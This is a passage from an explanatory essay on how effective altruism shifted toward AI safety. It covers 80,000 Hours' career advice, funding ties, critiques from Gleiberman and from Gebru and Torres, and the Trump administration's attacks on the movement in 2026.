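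80,000 Hours calls its shift towards AI a bet that may not pay off. It admits that other causes will become more neglected, and it still doesn't think everyone who wants to maximise their impact should work on AI. Its chief executive, who came to effective altruism through global health, told an upset reader that the organisation exists to help solve the world's most pressing problems, not to recruit for the movement. The reader replied that it still plays an enormous role in recruitment, and that losing some of this might be the biggest downside of the change. Someone who might have gone into global health after reading its advice in 2015 would now find advice mainly about AI.

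The largest funder of 80,000 Hours is Coefficient Giving, which had given it over $20 million by 2025, according to the encyclopedia entry *80,000 Hours*. So one grantmaker pays for many of the jobs in AI safety and for much of the advice that leads people to them. A funder convinced that AI is urgent would want to support both, so this needn't reflect bad motives. But a student who hears the same view from a career adviser, a fellowship and a prospective employer may mistake it for three independent opinions.

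The surveys allow a rough test of whether money also shapes what members believe. The collapse of FTX in November 2022 removed a large source of funds for catastrophic-risk work, and Open Philanthropy paused most of its new longtermist commitments. AI's rating still rose between 2022 and 2024, when it should have fallen if members' views simply followed funding. Animal welfare's rating also rose, with far less funding. Biosecurity's rating fell, as one would expect if funding mattered, so the evidence is mixed. Still, the surveys suggest that money influences which jobs people take more than which causes they rate highly.

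The first people to change cause also had weaker incentives to do so. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, but he published his change of mind about five years before the company existed. Someone who makes the same choice in 2026 joins an established profession with fellowships, conferences and very rich donors. Their reasons may be the same and just as sincere, but an observer can be less confident that those reasons alone persuaded them.

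### Was poverty only the public face?

Mollie Gleiberman argues in *Effective Altruism and the Strategic Ambiguity of 'Doing Good'* (2023) that from the beginning, the movement talked about global poverty to the public and new recruits while its core members focused on AI and existential risk. She traces the core members' agenda to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and other transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. On her account, longtermism looked like a sudden turn only to people who knew the movement through its public message.

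Some of the evidence fits. Ord published with Bostrom three years before co-founding Giving What We Can, which at first covered only poverty. In the surveys, people tend to start with poverty, and the most engaged members favour the long-term future. Matthews had written about effective altruists for the Washington Post, but when he arrived at the 2015 conference he still thought of them as "the bednets and cage-free commitments people".

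The movement is unlikely to have been hiding an AI agenda, since AI takeover was the subject of a public panel with Elon Musk and 80,000 Hours has openly ranked AI first since 2016. Karnofsky, the co-founder of the movement's best-known poverty organisation, spent years criticising the main AI risk group before he changed his mind. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement, told AFP that global health has received much more money than AI for many years. Funders could have spent far less on global health if they had wanted only a respectable front.

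Gleiberman's charge is therefore unconvincing as a claim about insincerity, although newcomers could easily have misjudged where the most active members were heading. However, according to Rethink Charity, Peter Singer warned in 2019 that a movement with existential risk as its public face would struggle to stay broad. Leading with AI may lose people who would have joined because of the work on bed nets, though a group that leads with poverty looks as if it is hiding something. It is probably fairest to tell recruits plainly how money, jobs and members' opinions are divided among the causes.

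### Forgetting what the work is for

Some effective altruists worry more about what happens to people after they get into AI safety than about how they got there. In *The Soul of EA is in Trouble*, Mjreard describes a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. They think the movement's ideas pointed them to the right problem and have no further use. Mjreard fears that people who stop comparing causes will lose sight of the good they set out to do. For example, a policy analyst might keep lobbying for an AI bill after amendments have made it useless, because passing AI bills has become her job.

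Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours agrees there are worrying signs, but says she has also met people in AI safety who question whether the field's prevailing plans are best for the world. She thinks it is hard to stay open to changing one's mind and still focus enough to achieve anything. One practical reason to keep the moral ideas in view, according to her organisation, is that people in some jobs, such as those at AI companies, can do a great deal of accidental harm. The disputes over OpenAI and Anthropic suggest this is right.

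Olvera is less worried. She says many people now join because they care about AI, not because of effective altruism, and that AI safety is becoming a separate movement. An engineer can test whether a model helps with cyberattacks, and an official can enforce export controls on chips, without any view on population ethics. The loss would matter more among the people who decide what the field should do next, or whether it should shrink.

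### The political attacks of 2026

In September 2026, as leaders of AI companies were calling for slower development, officials in the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism by name. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Pete Hegseth, its head, accused the movement of trying to force the military into submission with sanctimonious rhetoric. The White House wrote in a memo that the movement preferred "shrimp over families". David Sacks, an adviser to the president, called the movement's organisations part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for regulation.

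Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, see a political purpose in the Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism. The administration fears that regulation would help China and hurt the stock market, and attacking an odd-sounding movement may discredit the wider anxiety about AI before it leads to laws. The movement is an easy target, since 70 per cent of its members lean left and most are young, white, male and highly educated. But the anxiety extends well beyond its members. In a Politico poll, 63 per cent of Americans said AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

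Sacks is right that many of the groups share donors and ideas. That is a good reason to check their claims, but it doesn't make them false. The companies that regulation would restrain have much more money at stake. The line about shrimp is wrong about the movement's overall spending. Work on all farmed animals receives under $100 million a year, while GiveWell may direct about $1 billion in 2026, mostly to protect children in poor families. Olvera cites an estimate that GiveWell has saved about 340,000 lives. She also argues that people who think AI is more likely than not to kill everyone are a loud minority even within AI safety, and suspects that some of them exaggerate their certainty to spur action.

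On the left, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2024 that the race for human-level AI grew out of a family of ideologies, including effective altruism and longtermism, with roots in eugenics. They think companies use the language of safety to avoid accountability for systems that harm marginalised people and concentrate power, and that the movement helps them do it. The administration, by contrast, accuses the movement of holding AI companies back. Each complaint may be true of some members, since some lobby for regulation and others work at Anthropic.

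The history of an idea doesn't determine whether it is true. Some governance work, such as a duty to report serious incidents, would also serve Gebru and Torres's aims by helping people whom an AI system has already harmed. Their concern about power is harder to answer, because AI safety depends on a few donors whose fortunes increasingly come from AI companies. More funders would help only if their money came from outside AI companies.

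The attacks may also make future changes of cause harder to count. A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot* says effective altruism's brand is so toxic in many places that its good work is sometimes better off without the credit. Dario Amodei now distances himself from the movement, and Olvera says many people in AI safety would rather not use even the name "AI safety". A diplomat who moves from development aid to AI policy in 2027 may have read the same books as Olvera but never fill in the movement's survey.
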